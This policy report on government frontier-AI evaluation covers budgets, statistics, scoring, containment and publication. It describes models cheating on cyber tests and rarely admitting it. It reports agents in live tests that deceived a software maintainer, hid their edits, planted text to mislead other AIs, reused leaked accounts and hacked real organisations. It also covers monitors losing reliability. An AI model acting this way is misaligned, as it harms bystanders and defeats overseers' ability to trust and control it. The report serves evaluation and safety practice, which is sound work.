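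UK AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. An agency that cut the computing budget for every test to save money would therefore underestimate hacking ability more than medical knowledge. It might then rank a model's dangers differently from an agency that spent more.

The number of tokens an agent needs also rises steeply with the length of the task. A task that takes a human expert a minute uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task uses millions, and a week-long task uses billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model has completed the cyber range "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an agency with a limit of 25 million would report no successes in ten runs. Another agency testing the same model with a limit of 100 million might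 report six. Both reports would be accurate, but a minister who saw only the first would seriously underestimate what the model can do.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a paper from UK AISI, recommends reporting ability as a curve over a range of budgets. Two agencies can then compare their results at any budget that both covered, even if they stopped at different points. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the top score is a minimum estimate of the model's ability. If the curve is flat, the model may have reached its limit, or the test may have kept it from using the extra tokens.

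Producing such a curve can take little more compute than producing a single score. If evaluators record how many tokens an agent had used when it succeeded, one set of runs at 100 million tokens also shows roughly how the agent would have done with 10 million. This estimate is less accurate if the agent is told its token budget and paces its work to fit.

Even if evaluators agree on budgets, their tests will not show the most that a model can do. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some models now keep improving with far more computing than they ever used on one task in training, which makes dangerous abilities much harder to test for. If so, a rich attacker may be able to run a model with far more computing than any government can afford to test.

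### How many runs

Ten attempts per model are too few to show that Mythos Preview is twice as good as GPT-5.5 at "The Last Ones", even though Mythos Preview succeeded 6 times and GPT-5.5 succeeded 3 times.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the uncertainty. If a model succeeds in a share p of n runs, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

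For 3 successes in 10 runs, this is (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it is (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 31% to 83%. The Wilson interval is also useful when a model never succeeds. For 0 in 10, it is 0% to 28%, so the model might still succeed in more than a quarter of future attempts. A simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1−p)/n), gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which suggests that the model is certain to fail.

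The two models' results can also be compared directly. If the models were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The same is true of the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which also scored 3 and 6 out of 10. The later checkpoint may well be better, since it also completed a second range that the earlier one had failed to complete, but the scores on "The Last Ones" are weak evidence that it is.

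Agencies can work out in advance how many runs they need. Suppose the true success rates are 30% and 60%, and an agency wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the "power" of the test) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of runs for each model is approximately

n = (1.96√(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84√(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4))² / 0.3² ≈ 42,

where 0.45 is the average of the two rates. With ten runs each, the chance of detecting the difference would be only about one in four.

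An agency could afford 42 runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on UK AISI's hardest range cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, so 42 runs would cost about $7,000 and take roughly three days with ten running at once. Smaller differences are far more expensive to detect. To tell a 50% success rate from a 60% one, an agency would need almost 390 runs of each model, which would cost about $65,000 and take about 25 days per model. It would usually be wiser to report that the two models are too close to separate.

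Agencies that follow the same protocol can also combine their runs. If one agency saw 3 successes in 10 runs and another saw 6 in 10 with the same model, together they would have 9 in 20 and an interval of 26% to 66%, which is still wide but narrower than either agency's own. They can't combine runs that used different budgets or harnesses, because the combined success rate wouldn't describe any conditions that were actually tested.

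Repeated runs do not make up for having too few tasks. Suppose that a model always solves half of all possible tasks and never solves the other half. If two agencies each pick ten tasks at random and run each task 50 times, each agency has 500 results. But each has about a one-in-three chance of getting a score of 30% or less, or 70% or more, instead of 50%. Neither could detect this error from its own runs, because each task would give the same result every time.

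NIST AI 800-3 addresses this with statistical models called generalised linear mixed models. These treat the questions in a test as a sample from a larger pool, separate the variation caused by the choice of questions from other variation, and estimate how difficult each question is. NIST tried them on 22 frontier AI models and three public benchmarks and found that in many cases they estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. UK AI Security Institute researchers have released a similar tool, HiBayES, and another called optstop, which continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are stable. Evaluators who use optstop should publish their stopping rule, because anyone free to stop when the score looks right can skew the result.

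### Scoring, cheating and transcripts

Evaluators can turn the same successes and failures into very different scores. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt. It scores 10% if evaluators average the attempts, and about 65% if they give it ten attempts and count any success as a pass (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If they require it to succeed in most of the ten, it scores almost zero. The 65% is more relevant to a criminal who can retry unnoticed, and the 10% to one who gets a single chance.

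An automatic grader adds its own errors, since it may reject a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference answer. Agencies should use the same version of the grader and check it against the same set of human-graded answers. Otherwise, each agency's grader may match its own staff's marks quite well but not those of the other agency's staff.

Cheating is harder to handle because agencies first have to agree on what it is. UK AISI counts as cheating anything that breaks a rule or goes outside the limits of the task to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), models looked up answers online, got around network restrictions and attacked systems unrelated to the task. Some guessed, which other evaluators might not call cheating.

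The institute gave five models 475 runs each. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the rate of cheating ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher because the automated monitor could have missed some cases. When asked, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, so evaluators cannot rely on them to report their own cheating.

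In *Every Model Cheats*, a study by the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cyber tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. This rate looks much higher than UK AISI's because it covers only successful runs. Only 41.5% of runs succeeded, so successful cheats made up about 15% of all runs, close to the top of UK AISI's range. The comparison is inexact because UK AISI also counted attempts that failed. Kouremetis contrasts his result with NIST's finding of cheating in 0.3% of the logs from another test, Cybench. That gap is too large to be explained by a difference in counting, but the models, their internet access and how hard each team looked for cheating could all have contributed.

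Evaluators then have to decide how to score successful cheats. At Kouremetis's average rates, 1,000 runs would include 261 successes without cheating and 154 successful cheats. The score is 41.5% if evaluators count the cheats as successes, 26.1% if they count them as failures, and about 31% (261 out of 846) if they discard those runs.

How evaluators score cheating can change a result greatly. METR, a non-profit research group, measures a model's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The range is wide because the time horizon is the point where a curve fitted to the model's success rate crosses 50%, and a few doubtful successes on the longest tasks can move that point a long way. METR did not consider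 these figures robust.

When a model cheats, the best remedy is to close the loophole and repeat the run, since discarding the run or counting it as a failure hides whether the model could have succeeded without cheating. If there is no time to repeat it, agencies should publish all three scores and use the one that counts cheats as failures for comparisons. They should also report the cheats separately, because a model that breaks into the evaluators' computer to steal an answer has failed the exercise but shown considerable skill at hacking.

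Evaluators also have to give models the same instructions about cheating. When Kouremetis added increasingly strict warnings to the prompt, his measure of models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. Two agencies that use different warnings could therefore measure different cheating rates for the same model.

Evaluators can find much of this only by reading the transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and did. Long runs produce too much text for people to read in full, so evaluators use other language models to search it. In October 2026 UK AISI released a free tool that turns a transcript into an interactive report, so that reviewers can check an automated judgement against the passage it is based on. AISI's *Transect* (2026) warns that automated judgements can be wrong or misleading.

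Transcripts also let two agencies find out why they disagree without rerunning their tests. Suppose one reports a success rate of 30% and the other 50%. They exchange transcripts, and each scores the other's. If both find 30% in the first set and 50% in the second, the model behaved differently in the two evaluations, and they should look for a difference in version, harness or budget. If the first agency finds 30% in both sets and the second finds 50% in both, the disagreement comes from how they score. This would take a few days of reading, mostly of runs on the borderline between success and failure.

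### The joint testing exercises

The international network of institutes has tried common testing three times, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which found no published exercise after the third.

| Date | Subject | Who led or took part |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Pilot | The American, British and Singaporean institutes published the results |
| February 2025 | Languages and cybersecurity | The language tests involved nine members, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU |
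| July 2025 | AI agents | Singapore led on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain on cybersecurity; the United States did not take part |

The language tests examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. With the institutes' help, the organisers translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. They also compared language models with people as judges of the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) concludes that judges could describe a model's faults better if they could give an answer several labels. If a model refuses in its first sentence and then explains the crime anyway, a judge who has to choose between "refused" and "complied" can't record both, and two careful institutes could easily choose differently.

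In the agent exercise, two models acted as agents on the fraud and leakage tasks in nine languages, and two other models judged them. People then labelled the results and could see the judges' verdicts. This saves time, but it makes agreement between people and models weaker evidence that the models judged correctly, because an unsure reviewer is likely to accept the model's verdict. In a future exercise, at least some reviewers should work without seeing the verdicts. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) treats the exercise as a study of method and gives little weight to the scores.

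That was a reasonable priority while agent testing was new. But the exercise took place before Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra existed, and a method that works for short office tasks may not suit a 15-hour cyber-attack. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, also took no part in the exercise, the network's only published trial of agent testing.

Britain and the United States have done more with frontier models as a pair. They agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before release later that year, and worked together on Kimi K3 in 2026. Joint tests let two institutes share experts and learn how the other works, but they are poor evidence that the institutes would reach the same result separately, because a shared mistake would affect both. To check that, the institutes could each test the same model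 separately and record their results before comparing them. Kimi K3 would have been a convenient choice because its weights are public.

### NIST's guidance and UK AISI's software

In early 2026 CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, a draft voluntary guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March and described consistent practice in the field as "only beginning to emerge". The draft has already influenced other countries through NAAIMES, which built its July guidance on it.

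NAAIMES took three aims for a test protocol from NIST. The protocol should allow fair comparisons, resemble real use and keep costs down, but these aims often conflict. For example, an open internet connection makes a cyber test more realistic, but the web changes every day, so two agencies that run the test a month apart give their models slightly different tools. A saved copy of selected web pages would be less realistic but the same for everyone. Agencies could use the copy in their common runs and, where it is safe, the live web in their best-effort runs.

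The guidance is most useful on record-keeping. Evaluators should give each test a version number that shows whether a change altered the design, added material or only fixed a bug. They should record the model version, provider, settings, prompts and exact state of the code with every result. They should also label trial runs so that nobody mistakes them for final results.

Such records matter most when somebody finds a fault later. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator who discovers after three months that a harness was set up wrongly could identify which customers' runs were affected. In one case, several customers of Irregular, a testing company, publicly disclosed that agents had reached real systems, and Irregular traced the incidents to the same problem in one test scenario. An agency that had relied on another's result would need the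 same records to know whether to withdraw its own conclusion.

Common software makes these records easier to keep and exchange. UK AISI made its framework, Inspect, open source in spring 2024. Evaluators use Inspect to write prompts, give a model tools, run long conversations and grade the answers, and it logs what happened. The institute has since added dozens of ready-made tests and, in June 2026, an "Engineering Playbook" with more of its methods. The institute says governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect and its related tools. A British tester can therefore send a test to a colleague in Tokyo, who can run it without rewriting it.

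However, Inspect only makes a common protocol possible. Two agencies can both use it and still choose different budgets, prompts and graders, so their use of Inspect is weak evidence that their results are comparable. As with a shared test, a fault in shared software could also affect the results of every agency that uses it. Agencies could guard against this by occasionally repeating an evaluation with a different framework, such as Moonshot, which NAAIMES also recommends.

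*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which the British institute AISI published on 12 October 2026, argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. AISI wants to work out good practice with developers and other technical bodies, including CAISSI, rather than impose requirements. This work could later contribute to formal standards.

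If the institute is right about the timing, agencies will test more unfinished models, and it will become harder to be sure that two agencies tested the same version. A developer could help by giving every version it sends out a permanent identifier and telling each evaluator which versions the others received.

### Fixed procedures and changing tests

One objection to a common protocol is that it will be out of date by the time ten governments agree on it, and UK AISI's experience gives this some support. The institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens in its narrow cyber tasks so that results stay comparable over time, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. By May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were solving nearly all the longest tasks even under that limit, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Without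 the limit, success rates would have been too high for the institute to calculate a time horizon. But the limit also held down the scores of the strongest models, whose full ability matters most.

Another objection is that developers will train their models to pass the tests. They may do so accidentally, when test material gets into the training data, or deliberately, because a good score helps sell the product and a low score on a dangerous ability helps developers avoid regulators' attention.

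The usual reply is to keep the protocol fixed and change the tasks. An agency can publish its budget, scoring rule and harness while keeping the questions secret. NIST is trying something similar in an evaluation programme, launched in July 2026, that doesn't show developers the test data in advance. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* reported that the programme will begin with models that handle both images and text. Canada's institute favours being open about a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous data and jailbreaks.

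Changing the tasks makes scores harder to compare, because the new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones. School examiners handle this by repeating some questions from one year to the next, and evaluators could do the same. Suppose an agency reuses 30 of last year's tasks in a new set of 100. If a new model scores 20 points higher than its predecessor on those 30, the improvement cannot come from easier tasks, though it could come from the tasks having leaked. The agency can also use the repeated tasks to estimate how difficult the 70 new ones are.

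Secret questions also become less useful if developers can log them during tests. Having several agencies with separate sets of questions helps detect this. If a model's score jumps on the American set but not on the British one, and earlier models did about equally well on both, the American questions have probably leaked. Sharing every question would remove this check, so agencies should share some tasks to compare their methods and keep others private.

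The reply is weaker for the protocol, because budgets and harnesses go out of date as well as questions. A developer can also train a model to do well in a particular harness without having seen any of the tasks. Agencies should therefore expect to revise the protocol, perhaps once a year, and test a few models under both the old and new versions each time. If a model scores 40% under the old rules and 55% under the new ones, readers will know that the 15-point difference comes from the rules and not from progress. This would double the cost of testing those models for one round, but it is worth it to keep results comparable from one year to the next.

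### A model reporting form

Agencies could adopt a common reporting form well before they agree on a full protocol. The form would help readers see which differences in method might explain a disagreement, though it would not make the methods equivalent. The example below describes a hypothetical common run on a cyber range.

| Item | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What the evaluators wanted to learn, written down before the test | Can the model take over a defended office network without human help? |
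| Model | Exact version, provider, dates of access, known compression, safeguards on or off | Version 3.2, checkpoint of 4 May; developer's own servers, 6–12 May; no compression reported; safeguards off |
| Test | Name, version and number of tasks; how many are public, secret or reused | Office range 2.1.0; one task; secret; used in two earlier rounds |
| Elicitation | Settings tried, tasks used for tuning, staff time spent | 14 prompts tuned on a separate range; 60 staff hours |
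| Harness | Software and code version, tools, internet access, rules given to the model | Inspect, with the code version on file; Linux computer with standard hacking tools; no internet; targets outside the range forbidden |
| Budget | Reasoning effort, tokens per attempt, success at smaller budgets | High effort; 100 million tokens; 5% success by 10 million and 20% by 50 million |
| Runs | Number planned, started and completed; reasons for any losses; stopping rule | 42 planned and started, 40 completed, 2 lost to a server fault; number fixed in advance |
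| Scoring | What counts as success, how attempts are combined, how people checked the grader | Administrator password recovered; average of all completed runs; a person confirmed every success |
| Cheating | Definition, number of cases, score under each treatment | UK AISI's definition; 3 cases, all successful; 38% if failures, 41% if discarded, 45% if successes |
| Transcripts | How many people read and how many a program scanned; signs that the model recognised a test | People read 20, including all successes; a program scanned all 40; the model mentioned a test in 6 |
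| Result | Score with its 95% interval | 15 of 40, or 38% (24–53%) |
| Departures and limits | Differences from the common protocol, access refused, questions left open | No departures; the developer withheld the model's reasoning; attack from outside the network not tested |
| Corrections | Who keeps the logs and who will hear of a later fault | Logs kept for five years; the developer and three partner agencies |

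## How to run dangerous tests safely

To find out how well a model can hack, evaluators weaken its safeguards, give it tools and set it a harmful task. If the model can also reach the internet, little besides its training and the people monitoring it protects people outside the test. In the summer of 2026, this protection failed at UK AISI and in tests of several developers' models. Tests without a network connection are also risky. A biology transcript may contain working instructions for making a pathogen, and someone could steal the weights of a model held for testing.

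### The UK AISI incident of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine comparison of an old cyber range with a new one. The institute tested seven models on the two ranges in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

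In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It invented people to vouch for the code and pressure the project's maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent messages to real people, some with harmful files, and planted text meant to mislead other AI systems. A University of Texas at Dallas student who had nothing to do with the test warned the maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

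Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44. The runs were not independent, so these counts don't show that Mythos 5 misbehaves in a fifth of such runs. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public. One agent's misconduct may explain much of what followed.

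The agents used a connection that the institute had given them on purpose, and none broke out of its sandbox, the sealed environment that separates it from the institute's own systems. The institute had judged the risk of this connection acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people online, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. The prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, since agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

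The misconduct began on Saturday 25 July. On Tuesday morning, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but some of the activity was already three days old. The detection was partly luck, because the agent's disguised traffic triggered the alarm. An agent that pressured the same maintainer over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

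The British case is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, because UK AISI sells no models and its report is largely a list of its own mistakes. Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators had wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new products.

The institute does not know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and its evidence is mixed. The answer matters for judging the model, but much less for deciding how to run tests, because the maintainer receives the same malicious code whether or not the agent thinks he is fictional.

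### Breaches in contractors' tests

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had reached the internet from test environments belonging to outside companies and broken into real organisations, The Indian Express reported. Anthropic blamed misconfigured environments. At least two of the three organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them, according to SC Media. In one case, the model published malicious software and real computers ran it.

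With only three cases in 141,000 runs, such breaches are hard to find by reading transcripts. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of the three. Evaluators therefore need network records and automated searches that cover every run.

OpenAI's models reached a real website in a test run by Irregular. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026). A fictional target happened to have the same name as a real site, and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a basic weakness in that site. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the exercise. If so, the model was doing roughly what the testers had asked, and the testers were at fault. Meta disclosed a similar case, in which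 a model in development hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company made a configuration error, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one fault in one scenario, which shows that the risk remained after developers hired a specialist. The developers did not supervise the people who now controlled the network settings, and one mistake in those settings affected several clients. A government that sent its tests to a private laboratory or an FFRDC would face the same problem. However, a shared contractor can correct a fault for all its clients at once.

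Running tests in-house doesn't guarantee containment either. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from OpenAI's own sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the sandbox with code packages. Checking the sandbox's settings would not have revealed the flaw, so evaluators have to plan for the possibility that even a correctly configured sandbox will fail.

Anthropic halted outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and later resumed them with new requirements for the testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. OpenAI paused research workloads that could run code or use tools to reach the internet, and reviewed each one before letting it restart. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's new network controls should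 stop an intruder in one workload from automatically gaining wider access.

### UK AISI's changes

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident and promised to make three changes before resuming those evaluations. On 1 October, AISI announced that it had made all three with support from the NCSC and could restart most of its evaluation work.

The first concerned internet access. Staff now have to justify giving it to agents. The cyber ranges, where agents try to hack, also get fine-grained controls over what an agent can reach, which all the institute's other evaluations already had.

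The institute also introduced real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task. This monitoring may become less dependable. Evaluators commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. A rule that blocks all but a few internet addresses works even if the agent writes nothing down, so relaxing the network controls because the monitoring has improved would be unwise.

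The third change was to the tests. Designers should assume that a capable model may go beyond its assigned task, and limit in advance what it could do. They also have to check that the instructions are correct and that the intended solution works, because the institute thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules.

Its hardest range, Zero Energy, does not fit this last rule because it has no intended solution. Such a range can reveal abilities its builders did not foresee, but weaker models may find it impossible. UK AISI should probably keep open-ended tests like this one and reserve its tightest containment for them.

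The NCSC's help is valuable partly because an outsider is more likely to question a setting that the testing team has got used to. Its review still did not prevent a misconfigured router in Zero Energy, although that fault gave models no way out of the range.

The institute described its work up to October, which covered "most" evaluations, as a first phase. In August it had also promised to audit past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed and to seek an independent review by METR. Later in October, AISI (2026) set a demanding standard for the rest of the work: a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

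### Minimum conditions for a shared process

Governments that test the same models have a stake in one another's precautions. If ten institutes share a test range and one lets a model attack a third party, the developer may well withdraw its unreleased models from all ten. The summer's incidents suggest five conditions that each partner should meet.

**Isolation.** By default, an agent should have no route to the internet, to the evaluator's other systems or to other runs. Separating runs would have stopped agents at UK AISI from picking up each other's accounts. Before each round, a second team should try to connect to the outside from within the sandbox. This quick check would probably have exposed the fault in Irregular's scenario.

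Agencies also need a way to rate a sandbox's strength. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, recommends a draft scheme from March 2026 that divides a sandbox into seven layers, such as the network boundary and the handling of passwords. Each layer gets a strength score from 0, for no enforcement, to 4. The scheme is still under review, but separate scores are useful because an average can hide a weak layer. UK AISI's sandbox in July, for example, kept agents away from the institute's own systems but hardly restricted them on the internet. Partners should agree on a minimum score for every layer.

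Somebody outside the testing team should approve any test that combines weakened safeguards with a live connection. Each approval should cover one test of one model and then expire. UK AISI had the expertise it needed in July. It had published a benchmark for sandbox escapes in March, and in early July it described how its engineers had used frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. Its mistake was to leave an old decision in force while the models improved. With an expiry date, someone would have had to review that decision.

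Whoever is on duty, at the agency or at the developer, should be able to end any run without asking permission. The agency would lose little from a false alarm. Needlessly stopping ten runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range would typically waste at most about $1,700 and a day or so. Someone has to be on duty through nights and weekends, because the older GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours to solve the range, Help Net Security reported.

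**Incident reporting.** An evaluator should first warn the people its agent has affected, because they may not have noticed. The same day, it should tell the developer and everyone else who uses the same test environment, so that they can stop their own runs. It can publish an account once doing so no longer helps an attacker. UK AISI told GitHub, where the agent had posted its code, before publishing its account a week after the discovery.

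Evaluators should report near misses as well. In October Narayan announced changes to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the scheme's success would depend on whom it covers and how it defines an incident, and that someone must also monitor agents as they run. Evaluators could agree on a definition without waiting for the law. For instance, they could report any contact with an address outside the approved list, even if it did no damage.

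**Protection of weights.** It is usually safest to keep the weights on the developer's computers and have evaluators use the model remotely. Evaluators then have to guard their passwords, since a thief could use them to run the reduced-safeguard model until somebody noticed. Classified tests may require a copy in a government building, because an intelligence agency will not want to send its questions to a company's server. According to TechRadar, the research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for protecting weights, and partners could agree on one before accepting a copy.

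A model's weights are easier to protect because the file is so large. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, a full copy is 1,000 gigabytes. If a facility lets no more than ten gigabytes a day leave its network, stealing a full copy that way would take at least 100 days, which gives guards time to notice. The facility would need separate rules for portable drives.

### What a closed environment misses

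UK AISI had given models internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. A model that fails in a closed range might succeed if it could download a program or read about a newly discovered flaw. A government that relied on the result from the closed range could then place a dangerous model below its threshold.

When evaluators cut a test off from the internet, they can recover much of what they lose by supplying saved web pages, as in an ordinary run, along with hacking tools and lists of known security flaws. They can't include unsuspecting people for the model to deceive, but no responsible evaluator would allow that in an open test either. They can use consenting volunteers or simulated people instead.

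A more complete way to close off a test is to simulate everything. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) used other language models to generate the response to every command the tested model gave, so the tested model could not reach any real system. This works well for learning what a model will try to do, but it gives much weaker evidence of whether an attack would work, because a simulated server's responses can be plausible and still differ from a real server's. The tested model may also detect that the environment is simulated.

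What open tests reveal does not justify relying on bystanders to keep the public safe. The strongest argument for these tests is that they uncover behavior evaluators did not expect. UK AISI had not expected agents to target real people, and the real incidents prompted the simulated test of Astra. But a student and a volunteer maintainer, neither of whom had agreed to take part, ended up protecting the public from a government experiment, and the next maintainer may be less careful.

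As a compromise, agencies can run most tests without internet access and repeat a few with a short list of permitted websites, which the agent can read but not post to, while a person watches. Detecting a rise from 30% to 60% takes about 42 runs of each kind. At 15.4 hours a run, one person would need nearly 650 hours, or about 16 working weeks, to watch the supervised half. Someone who could follow five runs at once would need a little over three weeks. Agencies short of security engineers should probably reserve supervised runs for models that score just below a threshold, where internet access could change the decision.

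For the rest, evaluators can publish the result from the closed test range and state its limits. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that safe tests cannot reproduce real systems perfectly and should not try to, and that evaluators should disclose what their results leave out. If a model takes over a closed range in 30% of runs, an official should assume that an attacker with the same model, an equal budget and an internet connection could do at least as well.

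## Who sees the results and who controls the evaluators

The results of a government evaluation can go to the developer, other agencies of the same government, allied governments and the public. The American public has seen less of them since June 2026, when White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Some CAISI staff now reportedly answer to the White House. Britain's institute is as much a part of its government, but it publishes much of what it finds.

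### What each audience needs

To reproduce and repair a fault, a developer usually needs transcripts of the runs in which the model did something dangerous. Each transcript also reveals the task, so sharing it may leave evaluators with one fewer secret question. If evaluators also reveal the threshold for a designation, the developer could train a model to score just below it.

Evaluators' findings do reach developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence that CAISI found nothing, since it may have asked the companies not to publish its findings.

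Other agencies mostly need to know what to do. An agency that protects hospital networks wants to know which attacks a new model makes easier and when the model goes on sale, but it has little use for the evaluators' prompts. The more agencies receive the full report, the more people can leak the developer's trade secrets. A developer may also share less next time if one of those agencies is investigating it.

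Allied governments need a warning before a model reaches their networks, and enough detail about the test method to decide whether to repeat the test. They may also learn which attacks the testing country's networks can't stop. Sharing can be quick when the model is foreign to both sides. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

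Published results can help companies choose a model, and researchers who read them might spot a mistake. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, argued that CAISI's published findings on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models helped businesses avoid unsafe products. A report on what a new model can attack could also help criminals choose their tools, but they would probably find out within weeks of the model's release. The case for withholding a result is therefore strongest before the model is released, or before the developer has fixed a fault.

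Customers also want to know why a government has restricted a model. After the administration made Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five Democratic senators complained of a "black-box" process, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They warned that the process could push companies and governments towards Chinese models. They asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. That format would suit evaluation reports too.

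### How CAISI stopped publishing

On 11 May, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that the Commerce Department had removed, without explanation, its six-day-old announcement of CAISI's new testing agreements.

*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June syndicated in Hindustan Times, is the first-hand account of what followed. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that National Cyber Director Cairncross and other officials had instructed CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. White House officials had also ordered the removal of the May announcement. CAISI continued testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order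 gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The halt was therefore meant to be temporary. Officials met the August deadline for designing the new framework, but in November the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still said the centre had stopped publishing its research. The administration may consider running the framework part of implementing the order, but it has not said so.

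The halt was never complete, since the Kimi K3 assessment appeared six weeks into it. Officials may have made an exception for Kimi K3 because it is Chinese, or because UK AISI could have published the results anyway. NIST has also published CAISI's guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation, but CAISI's own reporting on particular models has mostly stopped.

Members of both parties objected. In June Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to justify the block on reports. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, since it had reportedly stopped publishing such findings. In its own AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study this and publish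 "as appropriate".

Such letters are a weak check. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. Her complaint, in the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), concerns the whole department, not CAISSI specifically. Members of the minority cannot issue subpoenas on their own. The department will find Democrats' questions harder to ignore from January 2027, when the party will run the committees.

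The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the new testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The move towards the White House

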